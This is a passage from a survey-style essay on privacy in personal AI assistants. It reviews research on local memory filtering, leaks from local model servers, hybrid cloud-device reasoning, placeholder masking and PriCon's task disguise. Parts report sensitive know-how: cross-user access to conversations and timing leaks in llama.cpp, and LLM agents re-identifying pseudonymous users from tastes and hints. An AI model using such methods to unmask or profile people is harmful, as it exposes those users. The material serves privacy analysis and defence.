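When a new item such as a web page or a conversation arrives, the device converts it to an embedding and compares it with the embedding of each preference. It drops the item if the similarity is below 0.3 for all of them. A small language model then reads the remaining items, discards those that don't really concern the preference they matched, and writes a short instruction for using each of the others. For a vegetarian, the instruction for a page about restaurants in Lisbon might be to use it for travel questions and mention only places with good meatless dishes.

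EPIC searches these instructions instead of the pages. It first moves the user's question towards the closest preference:

q̃ = (E(q) + E(p*)) / ‖E(q) + E(p*)‖

Here E(q) is the embedding of the question, E(p*) is the embedding of the preference most similar to the question, and dividing the sum by its length gives the result a length of 1. This moves a vegetarian's question about dinner in Lisbon closer to the instructions about meatless food.

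Lee and colleagues tested EPIC on four sets of questions that called for recommendations, arguments, explanations or conversation. A larger model judged whether each answer respected the user's preference without inventing one, contradicting itself or being unhelpful. The table compares EPIC with NV-Embed, a strong search model that searched everything. The scores are averages over the four sets.

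| Model writing the answer | Searching everything | EPIC | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 53.9% | 66.2% | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 53.9% | 72.7% | 18.8 |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 58.8% | 83.2% | 24.4 |

EPIC also needed 2,404 times less storage than NV-Embed. For one set of questions, it used 0.27 MB, compared with 142 MB for a simpler search method. Phones can easily spare 142 MB, so the gain in accuracy seems more important than the saving. On a Samsung folding phone, a search took 5 milliseconds, and sorting each new item took a quarter of a second on average.

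Most of the gain in accuracy comes from using the language model in the sorting. In one test, discarding items by similarity alone lowered the score from 40.9% to 37.3%. Adding the language model's check and its instructions raised it to 52.5%, and adjusting the question raised it to 54.1%. Part of that improvement may come from the instructions, which repeat the user's preferences to the model that writes the answer.

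EPIC has to be given the user's preferences. Lee and colleagues assume that the user has listed them or that other software has found them, but finding them is the step that failed half the time in the allergy test. EPIC discards any item that matches no preference, even one the user later needs, such as a record of the last boiler service. Good selection also doesn't make up for a small model, since the 4-billion-parameter model gained only half as much as the 20-billion-parameter one.

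### How private local software is

A compact list of someone's preferences and allergies is also useful to anyone else who gets hold of it, so its privacy depends heavily on the software that handles it. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, examined LM Studio and Ollama, two popular applications for running models at home, and llama.cpp, which such applications use to run the model. They put random codes into prompts and later checked whether the codes had ended up where they shouldn't be.

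Researchers monitored 205 sessions with Ollama and saw no attempt to contact an outside server. They also saw no prompts sent out by LM Studio. But prompts stayed in the computer's working memory longer than a user would expect, with 13 or 14 readable copies remaining after each answer. When twelve users took turns on one server, the researchers could still recover text from eleven of them at the end. A modified version of the server program that cleared some of this memory reduced the amount of recoverable text by 69%, but text from eleven of the twelve users was still there. After the program stopped, the researchers found no copies in the memory it had used.

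With the default settings the researchers tested, LM Studio also wrote prompts to an ordinary log file, where they could still read the prompts days later. Turning off one setting stopped this. The researchers found no such copies from Ollama.

An intruder needs a program running under the user's own account, such as a malicious browser extension or plugin, to get at these leftovers. Such a program can often read the user's documents too, so the added danger is modest on a computer with one user. The main problem is that a deleted conversation may survive in a log the user doesn't know about.

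The failures are more serious when several people share a server, as a family or small office might. In llama.cpp, a user with a valid key could open another user's saved conversation, and this worked in all 200 attempts. Response times could also reveal whether someone had already sent a prompt with a particular beginning. The researchers reported the flaws to the software's maintainers. In July 2026, they counted 32,723 Ollama servers that anyone on the internet could reach. Some owners may have intended that, but others probably thought they were running a private assistant.

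Keeping the only copy of the assistant's memory on the device also makes the device more valuable to a thief, or to police with a warrant. A locked phone with encrypted storage protects the memory fairly well, but anyone who removes the disk from an unencrypted laptop can read it. If the assistant's files go into a cloud backup and the backup company holds the key, the company has the record that the user was trying to avoid. Encrypting the backup with a key that only the user holds prevents this, but a user who loses both the key and the device can't recover the memory.

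Syncing has the same problem with keys. In addition, a phone and a home PC can share one encrypted memory, but the phone can't run the model that makes good use of it. The phone can send its questions to the PC instead, but for that to work away from home, the PC has to accept connections from outside. Unless its owner restricts those connections to the phone, the PC becomes a server that strangers can reach.

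## Keeping the records at home and borrowing reasoning from the cloud

A phone can store years of its owner's messages, but the models that use them well are too large to run on it. Hybrid systems leave the records with the user and use a cloud model for the difficult reasoning. Some are already on sale. *Your files stay put* (Nuñez, 2026) describes one that the search company Perplexity launched in September 2026. Its agent can start a task on a large cloud model and pass the confidential parts to a smaller model on the user's Mac.

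The privacy of such a system depends on what the two models send each other. They may send a general question, extracts from the records, or the answer itself, one word at a time.

### A question goes out and a plan comes back

*Privacy-Preserving LLM Interaction with Socratic Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests a strict version of this approach, in which the cloud model sees neither the records nor the answer. In its example, a user asks, "Why do I keep having fever?"

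The user's device sends only this question to a large cloud model such as GPT-4o. The cloud model returns a few sub-questions and a plan for reasoning about the answers, without trying to answer the original question. The sub-questions include how often the symptoms occur and whether the user has traveled recently. The plan lists cases, such as suspecting one illness if the fever follows a certain pattern and considering another if the user has been to a certain region.

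The device then converts the sub-questions to embeddings and uses them to search the user's records. It finds a note about a fever every two days and another about a trip to Africa. A small local model reads the plan and these notes and answers that the user may have malaria. A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem step by step, and the method is called "Socratic" because the cloud model contributes questions.

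GPT-4o never receives any information about the trip. But it can't adjust its plan to what the search finds, so the plan has to cover the likely possibilities in advance.

The protection depends on the assumption that the question itself isn't private, which Bae and colleagues state openly. Their own example casts doubt on this assumption, since anyone who asks why they keep having fever has disclosed a symptom. A provider that logged a year of such questions under one account would have a lasting behavioral record of the user's illnesses, plans and worries, even if no file ever left the phone.

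Agents make this worse because their software often adds stored context to a request before sending it. Seeam, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRIVSCOPE* that the added context can improve the result but can also include information the task doesn't need. A harmless question from the user may therefore be revealing by the time the agent sends it. The local model could first reword the question or mask the names in it, but the cloud model would then plan for a slightly different question.

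### Searching records that the server can't read

The records could stay on the phone, but Bae and colleagues put them on a server so that several devices can share them. They encrypt the records with a key that only the user's devices hold. The difficulty is searching the records without giving the server the key.

They use homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers. Decrypting the result gives what the same calculation would have given on the original numbers. The device encrypts the text of each record in the ordinary way and its embedding homomorphically, and uploads both. To search, the server compares the embedding q of a sub-question with the embedding k of every record:

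score = q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ + … + qᵣkᵣ

Here r is the length of the embeddings, and a higher score means a closer match in meaning. The server gets one encrypted score per record and can't read any of the scores. It sends them all to the device, which decrypts them and picks the best few. The server could in principle pick them itself, but comparing encrypted numbers is very slow.

If the device then asked for record 48,212 by number, it would reveal to the server's operator which records the user needs and when. Private information retrieval prevents that. In the simplest version, the device sends one encrypted number for each record, a 1 for the record it wants and a 0 for each of the others. The server multiplies every record by its number and adds up the products. The unwanted records become zeros, so the sum is the wanted record, still encrypted, and the server has processed every record the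 same way. Practical protocols compress the list of ones and zeros.

The encryption hardly affects the search if the server can read the embedding of the sub-question. On LoCoMo, a test of long-term memory, the best match then ranked first 99.97% of the time. When the device also encrypted the sub-question, that fell to 89.2%, though the best match was still in the top five 98.9% of the time. That small loss is probably worth accepting, since a readable sub-question about travel or medication lets the database company see what the user is looking for.

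Searching a million records took less than a second on a server running 64 parallel threads. Bae and colleagues describe a million records as realistic for one person, but they timed the search on a public collection of image embeddings rather than personal records such as email. The encrypted database takes up to 5.8 times as much storage as an unencrypted one. A million embeddings of 768 numbers, a common length, need about 3 GB at 4 bytes per number, and up to roughly 18 GB when encrypted.

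Three gigabytes would fit on a phone, so encrypted search is mainly useful to people who want the same memory on several devices or a backup in case they lose one. It also lets users delete records with less trust in the server's operator. The device sends the server a list of entries to remove, and the operator can't read any copies it secretly keeps. Running the language model on encrypted data is far slower than searching it, so the device decrypts the records it retrieves and runs the model on them locally.

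### Why the protected system scored higher

Surprisingly, the hybrid of GPT-4o and a local model with only 1 billion parameters scored 87.7 on LoCoMo, while GPT-4o with direct access to the data scored 80.6. The quality loss, as defined so far, is therefore negative. The table shows where the gain came from and includes results on MediQ, a test of medical reasoning about patients' records. The LoCoMo scores measure how closely an answer matches the correct one, so they aren't comparable with the percentages of correct answers that other researchers report for LoCoMo. The MediQ scores are percentages of correct answers.

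| System | Model that reads the records | LoCoMo | MediQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answering directly | Cloud | 80.6 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o, with sub-questions and a plan | Cloud | 92.6 | 67.3 |
| Local model, answering directly | Local | 64.6 | 32.1 |
| Local model, with its own sub-questions and plan | Local | 82.0 | 32.5 |
| Hybrid, GPT-4o plans and the local model answers | Local | 87.7 | 59.7 |

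The hybrid beat GPT-4o because it took extra steps that GPT-4o had not been told to take. When GPT-4o wrote the sub-questions and the plan and then also read the records, it scored 92.6, which is the fair comparison and 4.9 points above the hybrid. The small local model scored 82.0 by taking the same steps without any help from the cloud. So on this test the cloud model adds 5.7 points to a fully private system, but the user has to reveal the question to the cloud.

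The choice of baseline also matters because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another cloud model of the time, scored 89.8 when it answered directly, higher than any of the nine hybrids that Bae and colleagues tried. When Claude did the planning for the 1-billion-parameter model, the pair scored 84.3, which is 5.5 points lower than Claude alone.

Most of the benefit on LoCoMo came from the plan. Searching with GPT-4o's sub-questions retrieved only 44.1% of the records labeled relevant in the test, about twice as many as searching with the local model's own. But giving the hybrid exactly the right records raised its score only from 87.7 to 89.3. The local model scored 77.8 with the right records and no plan.

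On the medical test, the hybrid beat the local model by 27.6 points, compared with 23.1 on LoCoMo, although Bae and colleagues describe the medical improvements as relatively smaller. But it scored 22.1 points below GPT-4o, so a patient who wanted the best answer would lose a lot by using it. About 14.5 of those points were lost to the extra steps, which lowered GPT-4o's score from 81.8 to 67.3 even when it did everything itself, possibly because diagnosis depends on what the record shows and GPT-4o had to write the plan before seeing it. The remaining 7.6 points were lost by having the small model write the answer.

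The medical result shows that a private system can usefully borrow medical knowledge from the cloud. The patients' records were short enough that the search found most of them anyway. The local model gained almost nothing from a plan it wrote itself, but its score nearly doubled with GPT-4o's plan. The small model lacked medical knowledge, which isn't personal and can be sent from the cloud to the phone without trouble.

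Both tests grade answers to questions, but a personal agent has to carry out whole tasks, and models of this size complete almost none of them on their own. A plan from the cloud might help, but this experiment doesn't test that. Its models also date from 2024, and newer ones would change the scores for both the local and the cloud models.

### Sending back extracts

A cloud model can use information from the records in its planning if it can send queries about them and receive the replies. *Minions* (Narayan, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind, built to save money. Cloud companies charge for every token their models read, so a long document is much cheaper to process if a free local model reads it.

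In the simplest version, the local model has the document, the cloud model has the question, and they exchange messages until the cloud model is ready to answer. This went wrong because the cloud model gave complicated instructions about long texts, and small models handle both badly. In a separate test of simple extraction tasks, splitting the instructions into separate requests improved a 3-billion-parameter model's performance by 56 points.

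The Minions system therefore has the cloud model write a short computer program, which runs on the user's machine. The program cuts the document into pieces and pairs each with a simple instruction, such as finding the total revenue for 2015. A fifteen-line program can create hundreds of these jobs. For each job, the local model either abstains or returns an explanation, a citation from the text and an answer. The user's machine discards the abstentions and sends the rest to the cloud model, which writes the final answer or starts another round.

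Narayan and colleagues tested this on financial reports, patients' health records and scientific papers. The table gives average results over the three sets for Llama models on the device and GPT-4o in the cloud.

| System | Correct answers | Cloud cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reads the whole document | 72.4% | $0.233 |
| Minions, 8-billion-parameter local model | 70.9% | $0.042 |
| Minions, 3-billion-parameter local model | 66.2% | $0.052 |
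| Free chat, 8-billion-parameter local model | 63.0% | $0.008 |
| 8-billion-parameter model alone | 44.4% | – |
| 3-billion-parameter model alone | 21.3% | – |

With the larger local model, the quality loss is 1.5 points overall and 0.8 points on the health records alone (74.0% against 74.8%). This is much smaller than the 22 points that the Socratic method lost on MediQ. The two medical tests are different, so the losses aren't directly comparable, but a large difference is to be expected because the cloud model in Minions sees the relevant parts of the record.

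Sending only the relevant passages to the cloud still exposes private information, most obviously through the citations. Narayan and colleagues say they don't address privacy, though they suggest combining their system with methods that do. If the question is whether a patient's new drug is safe, the local model will abstain on the pages about parking and insurance and send the lines about the kidney disease and the dose. The cloud model reads far less text than before, but that text is the most sensitive part, so a low bill is a poor measure of how much the provider has learned.

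A rising bill does mean that the cloud model is reading more text, though. Cutting documents into pieces of 5 pages instead of 100 raised accuracy by 11.7 points and made the cloud model read 2.4 times as much. Using more rounds of messages also raised accuracy and cost. A developer who tunes such a system for quality will tend to send more of the user's records to the cloud without deciding to.

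### An agent that plans locally

Yixuan Li, a master's student at Imperial College London, tried to put a firm limit on what a personal agent sends to the cloud. Li described the project in *Building a Privacy-Aware Personal Agent with Microsoft Foundry Local*, a November 2026 post on Microsoft's developer blog. Foundry Local is Microsoft's software for running models on one's own computer. One of the project's two supervisors was a Microsoft employee.

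In this design, a local Qwen model with 7 billion parameters breaks a request into subtasks, searches the user's calendar, mail and documents, and produces a first result for each subtask. A cloud model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, may then refine that result. It receives only a fixed form with the task type, the instruction, the local result and a few constraints, such as keeping the citations. The form has no field for the original files, and the software replaces names and other details it detects with placeholders before sending it.

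Fixed rules decide whether a subtask goes to the cloud. It stays on the device if the masking fails, the software finds a critical secret such as a password, or the agent has used up its allowance of cloud calls. Otherwise, the system calculates a score from the local model's confidence and the nature of the task, and compares it with a cutoff of 0.5. Li warns that this score is a rule of thumb, not a real probability. The system checks the cloud's reply for leaked values, invented placeholders and missing citations, and uses the local result if it finds a problem.

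The tests covered three kinds of office work. The agent had to work out which commercial terms were current when signed agreements, older versions and drafts disagreed. It also had to prepare a meeting briefing by following a calendar event to related emails and documents, and to check whether a file met the conditions for archiving, writing a note only if the task allowed it. Over 405 runs, selective help from the cloud improved the quality of the work, and the raw sensitive details stayed on the device.

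This is closer to a personal agent's job than answering questions about a conversation. But the data are synthetic, which probably inflates the privacy result more than the quality result. Whoever invents a mailbox also decides which details in it are sensitive, and software finds an email address or a phone number much more easily than a sentence that identifies someone without naming them. Keeping the raw details at home also doesn't prevent all leaks, because the cloud model still receives a description of the task and the evidence. In *PLANTWIN*, a related design in which a cloud model plans from abstract descriptions of the user's files and tools, an adversary who studied the structure of those descriptions could still identify some of what they described.

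### Two models writing one answer

Some researchers have gone further and dropped the messages altogether. In joint decoding, a cloud model and a local model write the same answer together, one token at a time. The cloud model has only the question and the answer so far, while the local model also has the private text. Before each token, both calculate how likely every possible next token is, and the system combines the two estimates:

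p(w) = α · p_cloud(w) + (1 − α) · p_local(w)

Here w is a possible next token and α is the weight of the cloud model. *Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) sets α to 0.3. One of the paper's test questions asks which drug would improve a man's chance of survival. The private text adds that he is 70 and has severe heart failure, and the correct drug is spironolactone. Suppose the cloud model, which isn't given the private text, assigns spironolactone a probability of 0.2 and some other drug 0.5, while the local model assigns them 0.6 and 0.1. The combined probabilities are 0.48 and 0.22, so the two models together select the correct drug, while the cloud model alone would have selected the other one.

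This approach raised scores on 1,000 medical questions. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 38.7% without the private text, and one with 3 billion parameters scored 50.1% with it. Together they scored 66.4%. A pair of Qwen models scored 59.6% together, while the better of the two scored 44.5% alone. Zhang and colleagues don't compare these results with those of a cloud model that also has the private text, so we don't know how much quality is lost by withholding it.

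The private text never leaves the device, but the cloud still receives data for every token. In one arrangement, the device uploads the local model's probabilities and the cloud combines them with its own. In the other, the cloud sends its probabilities to the device, which chooses the token and sends it back so the cloud model can predict the next one.

Uploaded probabilities reveal private information because the local model computes them from the private text. For the man with heart failure, "heart" and "failure" may repeatedly rank among the likely next tokens, even if the answer never uses them. A single chosen token reveals less, but the tokens add up to an answer, and a cloud model that has received "to reduce the strain on his weakened" can predict what comes next.

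To measure this, Zhang and colleagues marked the phrases in each private text that were needed to answer the question. They then checked how many of the tokens in those phrases appeared among the 100 most likely next tokens at any point while the models wrote the answer. When the device uploaded its probabilities, 56.6% of the marked tokens appeared with the Qwen models and 68.5% with the Llama models. When it returned only the chosen tokens, the figures were 43.0% and 58.8%, counted among the cloud model's own predictions. The researchers also used a simple prompt to ask the cloud model to rebuild the private text from these lists. With the Qwen models, its attempts contained about 40% of the original words under either arrangement. A determined attacker could probably recover more with a better prompt.

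The audit counts as leakage a few words that a cloud model could guess from the question alone. A question about drugs and survival, for example, already suggests serious illness.

Zhang and colleagues also built a defense, CoVEIL, which weighs how much each piece of information helps the answer against how strongly it seems to depend on the private text. A setting called the privacy weight sets the balance between the two. The results differ greatly between the two arrangements, as shown in these figures for the Qwen models on the medical questions.

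| What the device sends | Privacy weight | Accuracy | Private tokens exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All its probabilities | No defense | 59.6% | 56.6% |
| Selected probabilities | 1 | 59.0% | 13.4% |
| Selected probabilities | 16 | 51.9% | 5.8% |
| The chosen token | 0 | 59.3% | 43.0% |
| A safer token | 1 | 56.3% | 40.4% |
| A safer token | 4 | 20.2% | 25.6% |

Cutting the uploads seems to have almost no downside. Most of the reduction is possible because the cloud doesn't need the whole list of probabilities. Even with the privacy weight at zero, CoVEIL's formula calls for uploading at most one probability per step, the one for the token that the two models together prefer. That is enough for the cloud to choose the same token as it would with the whole list.

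But the fall from 56.6% to 13.4% probably overstates the protection, because it counts only the private tokens in what the device uploads. The cloud also has the answer so far, which is nearly the same in both arrangements. When Zhang and colleagues counted the tokens that the cloud model could predict from that partial answer, they found 43.0%. A curious provider could make the same predictions when the device uploads probabilities.

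The remaining leak is in the answer itself, and it is much harder to prevent. An answer that fits one patient's record reveals something about that record, and in joint decoding the provider reads every word of the answer. The device can only choose tokens that reveal less about the patient, and each such choice makes the answer worse. With the privacy weight at 4, the pair's accuracy was 20.2%, worse than guessing among the four options, and the cloud model's predictions still included a quarter of the private tokens. Under the Socratic method, the local model writes the answer on the device, so the provider never sees it.

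## Replacing names and numbers before the cloud sees them

A personal agent can also leave its memory and reasoning in the cloud and hide only certain details. Software on the user's device replaces each name, number or diagnosis with a label before sending a message, and puts the original back when the answer returns. The cloud company still stores the user's conversations, but with labels in place of those details.

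*MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind, built at the Shanghai company MemTensor with the phone maker Honor. Unlike the tools that add noise to prompts, the system uses no randomness and offers no ε, and it hides only the private information it recognizes.

### One message, out and back

A small model on the device, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, reads each message and marks the sensitive details. For each one it gives the exact words, a type such as "phone number", and a level from PL2 to PL4. The table also shows PL1, the lowest level, which the model leaves unmarked.

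| Level | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| PL4 | Secrets that a thief could use at once | Passwords, verification codes, private keys |
| PL3 | Details whose exposure could do serious harm | Diagnoses, bank cards, travel routes, religion |
| PL2 | Details that identify someone, alone or combined | Name, phone number, employer, job title |
| PL1 | Preferences, habits, mood and style | Liking science fiction, running at six every morning |

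In one of the paper's examples, a user called Zhang San gives a phone number, reports insomnia and a diagnosis of mild depression, asks the assistant to enter the verification code 89757, and mentions liking spicy food. The small model marks the name, the number, the diagnosis and the code. The cloud would receive something like "I'm REAL_NAME_1, on PHONE_NUMBER_1. I can't sleep, and the doctor found MEDICAL_HEALTH_1. Please enter VERIFICATION_CODE_1. I like spicy food." The device keeps a table that pairs each label with the original text. If Zhang San gives the same number again next month, the software uses the same label, so the cloud can match the two mentions.

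The cloud model works on the masked text, and its memory software saves notes from that text, such as that the user has insomnia and likes spicy food. If Zhang San later asks what the doctor said, the cloud finds the right note and answers with the label MEDICAL_HEALTH_1. The device looks up the label and shows Zhang San "mild depression" instead.

The table lets users delete a fact without relying on the provider. Once the device erases the entry for MEDICAL_HEALTH_1, every copy of that label in the cloud is meaningless, including copies in logs and backups. But a user who loses the only copy of the table also loses the facts stored in it.

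The cloud can retrieve a masked fact, but it can't reason about it. If a user with a penicillin allergy asks what to take for a sinus infection, the cloud model can't work out which antibiotic to avoid from a note about MEDICAL_HEALTH_2. Restoring the word afterwards doesn't help, because the model has already written its advice.

### What the labels cost

Chen and colleagues tested MemPrivacy with three memory systems: LangMem, Mem0 and Memobase. They invented 40 users, generated long conversations containing almost 30,000 sensitive details, and asked 615 questions about them. GPT-4.1 handled the memory and answered the questions, and GPT-5.2 graded the answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when MemPrivacy masked everything at PL2 or above.

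| Protection | LangMem | Mem0 | Memobase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.37 | 68.62 | 38.62 |
| Typed labels (PHONE_NUMBER_1) | 64.07 | 67.89 | 37.89 |
| Untyped labels (MASK_1) | 58.70 | 63.90 | 33.90 |
| Plain blanking (***) | 38.70 | 26.75 | 21.63 |
| Typed labels, with GPT-5.2 marking the details | 54.03 | 32.21 | 33.56 |

With Mem0, typed labels lower the score by 0.73 points, or four to five questions out of 615. Untyped labels lower it by 4.72 points, because the cloud can't easily connect a question about a phone number with a note that contains only MASK_1. Blanking lowers it by almost 42 points, but many of the questions ask for exactly the details that blanking removes, and the device can't restore them.

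The last row is harder to explain, since GPT-5.2 is a far larger model than the one on the device. Details it misses stay in the text, where the cloud can use them, so misses shouldn't lower the score. The score probably drops because GPT-5.2 marks too much, marks the wrong stretch of text or labels the same detail inconsistently. About 65% of what it marked was right, with partial credit for near misses, compared with 87% for the largest MemPrivacy model.

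So these accuracy figures don't measure privacy. A model that marked nothing would score 68.62 with Mem0, the best result in that column. How much the cloud can still read depends on how well the small model finds the details.

### What the small model misses

The largest MemPrivacy model has an F1 score of 85.97% on this test. F1 combines the share of private details a model finds with the share of its marked details that are correct. On 20 users from PersonaMem-v2, the test of unstated preferences described earlier, the model scores 94.48%. The second score is probably closer to ordinary use, because the first test's invented conversations are packed with private details, about 749 per user compared with 119 in PersonaMem-v2.

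A score of 86% doesn't mean that 14% of the details got through, because the scoring gives only partial credit when the model finds a detail but picks the wrong level or type. With partial credit, the model found 87.15% of the details on the harder test and 95.11% on the easier one. It therefore missed at most 96 of 749 details per user on the harder test and 6 of 119 on the easier one.

Even six may be too many in a lasting memory. If the software masks a user's name in a hundred messages and misses it in one more, anyone with the full record can connect that name to the other hundred. Consistent labels make this easier, since everything about REAL_NAME_1 belongs to the same person. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026) describes a scheme that gives the same detail a different label in each session, so that the provider can't directly match the labels across sessions. That suits separate chats better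 than long-term memory, which has to recognize that two sessions concern the same doctor.

The comparison with other models somewhat favors MemPrivacy. Chen and colleagues trained it on 26,000 exchanges generated in the same way as the harder test, so it learned their rules from examples, while the general models had only a written description. MemPrivacy still led on PersonaMem-v2, which it had not trained on, but the best general model came close, with 92.18%. The smallest version of MemPrivacy, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 93.40% there and would fit easily on a phone. It took 0.43 seconds per message on a data-center chip, so it would take longer on a phone.

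### What stays readable on purpose

The more serious weakness is that MemPrivacy's instructions forbid the small model to mark anything at PL1. Users can choose the level at which masking starts, and the published algorithm accepts PL1, but choosing it would change nothing because the model never marks PL1 details. Chen and colleagues do this to protect personalization, since an assistant that can't see that Zhang San likes spicy food can't use that preference to recommend a restaurant. They acknowledge in their definition of PL1 that such details are "still potentially linkable or inferable".

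Habits and preferences are the core of a behavioral record. The instructions list examples of details to ignore, including running at six every morning, feeling under pressure lately and having a quick temper. Everyday spending, such as 86 yuan at a supermarket, is also to be ignored, but a payment to a fertility clinic is not. After a year, the cloud would hold a detailed account of how one person lives, eats, spends and feels, with the name and phone number removed.

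The results on PersonaMem-v2 support this criticism. With Mem0, the assistant chose the answer that suited the user 55.42% of the time without protection and 54.71% with typed labels. Chen and colleagues rightly present the small difference as preserved quality, but it also means the cloud could infer the user's tastes almost as well as before.

People often share this kind of readable information with chatbots. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages from ChatGPT histories that users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan had donated for research. Of the messages with personal information, 18.7% concerned lifestyle and habits and 11.6% concerned mental state, personality and mood. Those categories roughly match PL1, so MemPrivacy would leave much of the content of nearly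 a third of the personal messages in clear text.

Some secrets don't fit any of the categories. In *PrivacyBench*, Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out that a planned resignation often contains no standard identifier. MemPrivacy could hide the employer and the job title and still leave the sentence "I'm handing in my notice in March, but my boss doesn't know yet."

MemPrivacy protects against some serious harms. A thief who copied the cloud memory would get no passwords, card numbers or addresses except those the small model had missed. Masking only PL4 lowered scores by 0.33 points or less on the three memory systems in the harder test, so there is little reason for any assistant to store credentials in readable form.

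### From a pseudonym to a person

Masking the text of a message doesn't hide the account that sent it, and someone who pays for an assistant has usually given the provider an email address and a card number. The provider therefore rarely has to work out whose profile it has. The difficulty of identifying a user from the text matters more when a thief copies only the memory database, or when a researcher or advertiser receives the text without the account details.

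*PromptGraph* (2026) distinguishes two things a reader of masked text might try. One is to recover the hidden words from the surrounding text, for example by guessing a hospital's name from a description of its location. The other is to infer facts about the user that the text never states.

Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which users described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked an open model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, to infer age group, gender and country from the remaining histories of 1,057 users. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always guessing the most common answer. For most users whose gender or country it got right, the first 5% or so of the history was enough.

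The country score probably overstates what a reader could infer from MemPrivacy's output, because writing in Portuguese was a strong clue that a user lived in Brazil and city names may have remained in some messages. Many of the other inferences relied on stereotypes. The model treated technical questions as a sign that the user was a man, and it classified almost half of the women as men. It correctly identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. A wrong profile can also harm a user, for example if an advertiser uses it to decide who sees a job ad.

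Naming the person is harder, but tastes alone can be enough. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) split the activity of each of 9,781 Reddit users who had discussed films in more than one community into two profiles. They reduced the profiles to film titles, estimated ratings and dates, and had language models match them. When they tuned the system so that 90% of its matches were correct, it matched the profiles of 3.1% of users whose two profiles had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more. Film tastes are PL1, so an assistant that uses MemPrivacy would keep them readable and add to them for years.

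Identification rates were higher for richer profiles. Lermen and colleagues removed names, web links and usernames from the profiles of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News and gave the profiles to an agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were right, at a cost of one to four dollars per person. The rate would probably be much lower for MemPrivacy's output, because these profiles still included employers and universities, which MemPrivacy masks, and because the users had publicly linked their accounts to their real names, so they may have been less careful than most. The agent also identified 9 of 33 scientists by their research topics, using partly redacted interviews about how they use AI.

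*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary chats with placeholders, the closest case to MemPrivacy's. The researchers selected 30 conversations that touched on private matters from 1,916 of their own group's ChatGPT sessions, and replaced names, email addresses and file paths. An agent with web access combined hints about workplace, research topic, role and dates, and correctly named one person. Most of the other conversations led only to a broad group of candidates. Since no more than 12 people could have written the sessions, and the agent read just 30 conversations, the result shows that identification is possible but not how often it would succeed with a year's worth of memory.

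Re-identifying people takes less skill than it used to. Ko and colleagues repeated the Netflix attack with a GPT-5-based agent given only general instructions. With two approximate ratings per person and a pool of 1,000 subscribers, the agent found the right record 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the 2008 algorithm designed for the task. With eight ratings, both were right about 98% to 99% of the time.

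### Hiding what the user wants

Even if the software hid everything about the user, the request would still show what the user was trying to do. *Ask Without Telling* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of a health authority that has to divide scarce medical supplies among hospitals during an outbreak. A small local model isn't good enough at such planning, so it sends the request to a cloud model after removing the hospitals' names, stock levels and demand figures. The request still describes hospitals competing for scarce supplies, so anyone who reads it can guess that there is a public-health emergency.

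Their system, PriCon, changes the problem instead of its details. The local model first writes the task in neutral mathematical form. For each type of supply, it has to

minimize Σ w_h · ℓ(d_h − x_h), with 0 ≤ x_h ≤ d_h and Σ x_h ≤ B

Here d_h is what hospital h needs, x_h is what it gets, w_h is its priority, B is the stock, and ℓ measures the harm done by a shortage. The local model then restates the problem as one of a data center dividing its graphics processors among AI training jobs. Hospitals become training jobs, supplies become types of processor, and urgency becomes job priority. The cloud returns a method for dividing the processors, and the device applies it to the hospitals using the real numbers, which never left the device.

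In one worked case, three hospitals need 8, 5 and 7 units, have priorities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and share a stock of 10. The method gives them 6, 2 and 2. That is the best division if, for instance, the harm grows with the square of the shortage, since 0.5 × 2² + 0.3 × 3² + 0.2 × 5² = 9.7 and every other division gives a higher total.

The data-center story hides the hospitals but still shows that someone is rationing something. To hide that too, PriCon turns the task into a search for the shortest route. Each point on the map stands for the number of units handed out so far, and each step serves one more hospital, with a length equal to the harm from that hospital's shortage. The best division corresponds to the route 0 → 6 → 8 → 10, and the device recovers the hospitals' shares from the differences between the points. The cloud sees only a question about finding the shortest route for data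 through a communication network.

Wang and colleagues tested PriCon on 100 tasks, using each of three smaller models as the local model and DeepSeek-V4 Pro as the cloud model. They then asked the cloud model to guess the original task's setting (such as hospitals) and operation (such as rationing) from everything it had received. The table shows how often its first guess was right, with ranges covering the three local models.

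| What the cloud receives | Setting guessed | Operation guessed |
|---|---|---|
| The original request | 94–98% | 95–99% |
| The request without sensitive values | 93–96% | 95–99% |
| The request among 5 decoys | 9–10% | 26–30% |
| The request among 20 decoys | 3–8% | 18–30% |
| The same operation in a new story | 0% | 31–59% |
| A different operation in a new story | 0% | 0% |

Removing the values made almost no difference. Decoys, plausible false requests sent along with the real one, helped more, but with 20 of them the average task took 36 to 40 rounds of messages and 11.4 to 12.7 million tokens. The full disguise took about 7 rounds and 2.3 to 2.5 million tokens, still roughly four to five times as many as asking openly. Some of those rounds are follow-up questions, which the local model asks when it can't carry out the cloud's method and which it also has to disguise.

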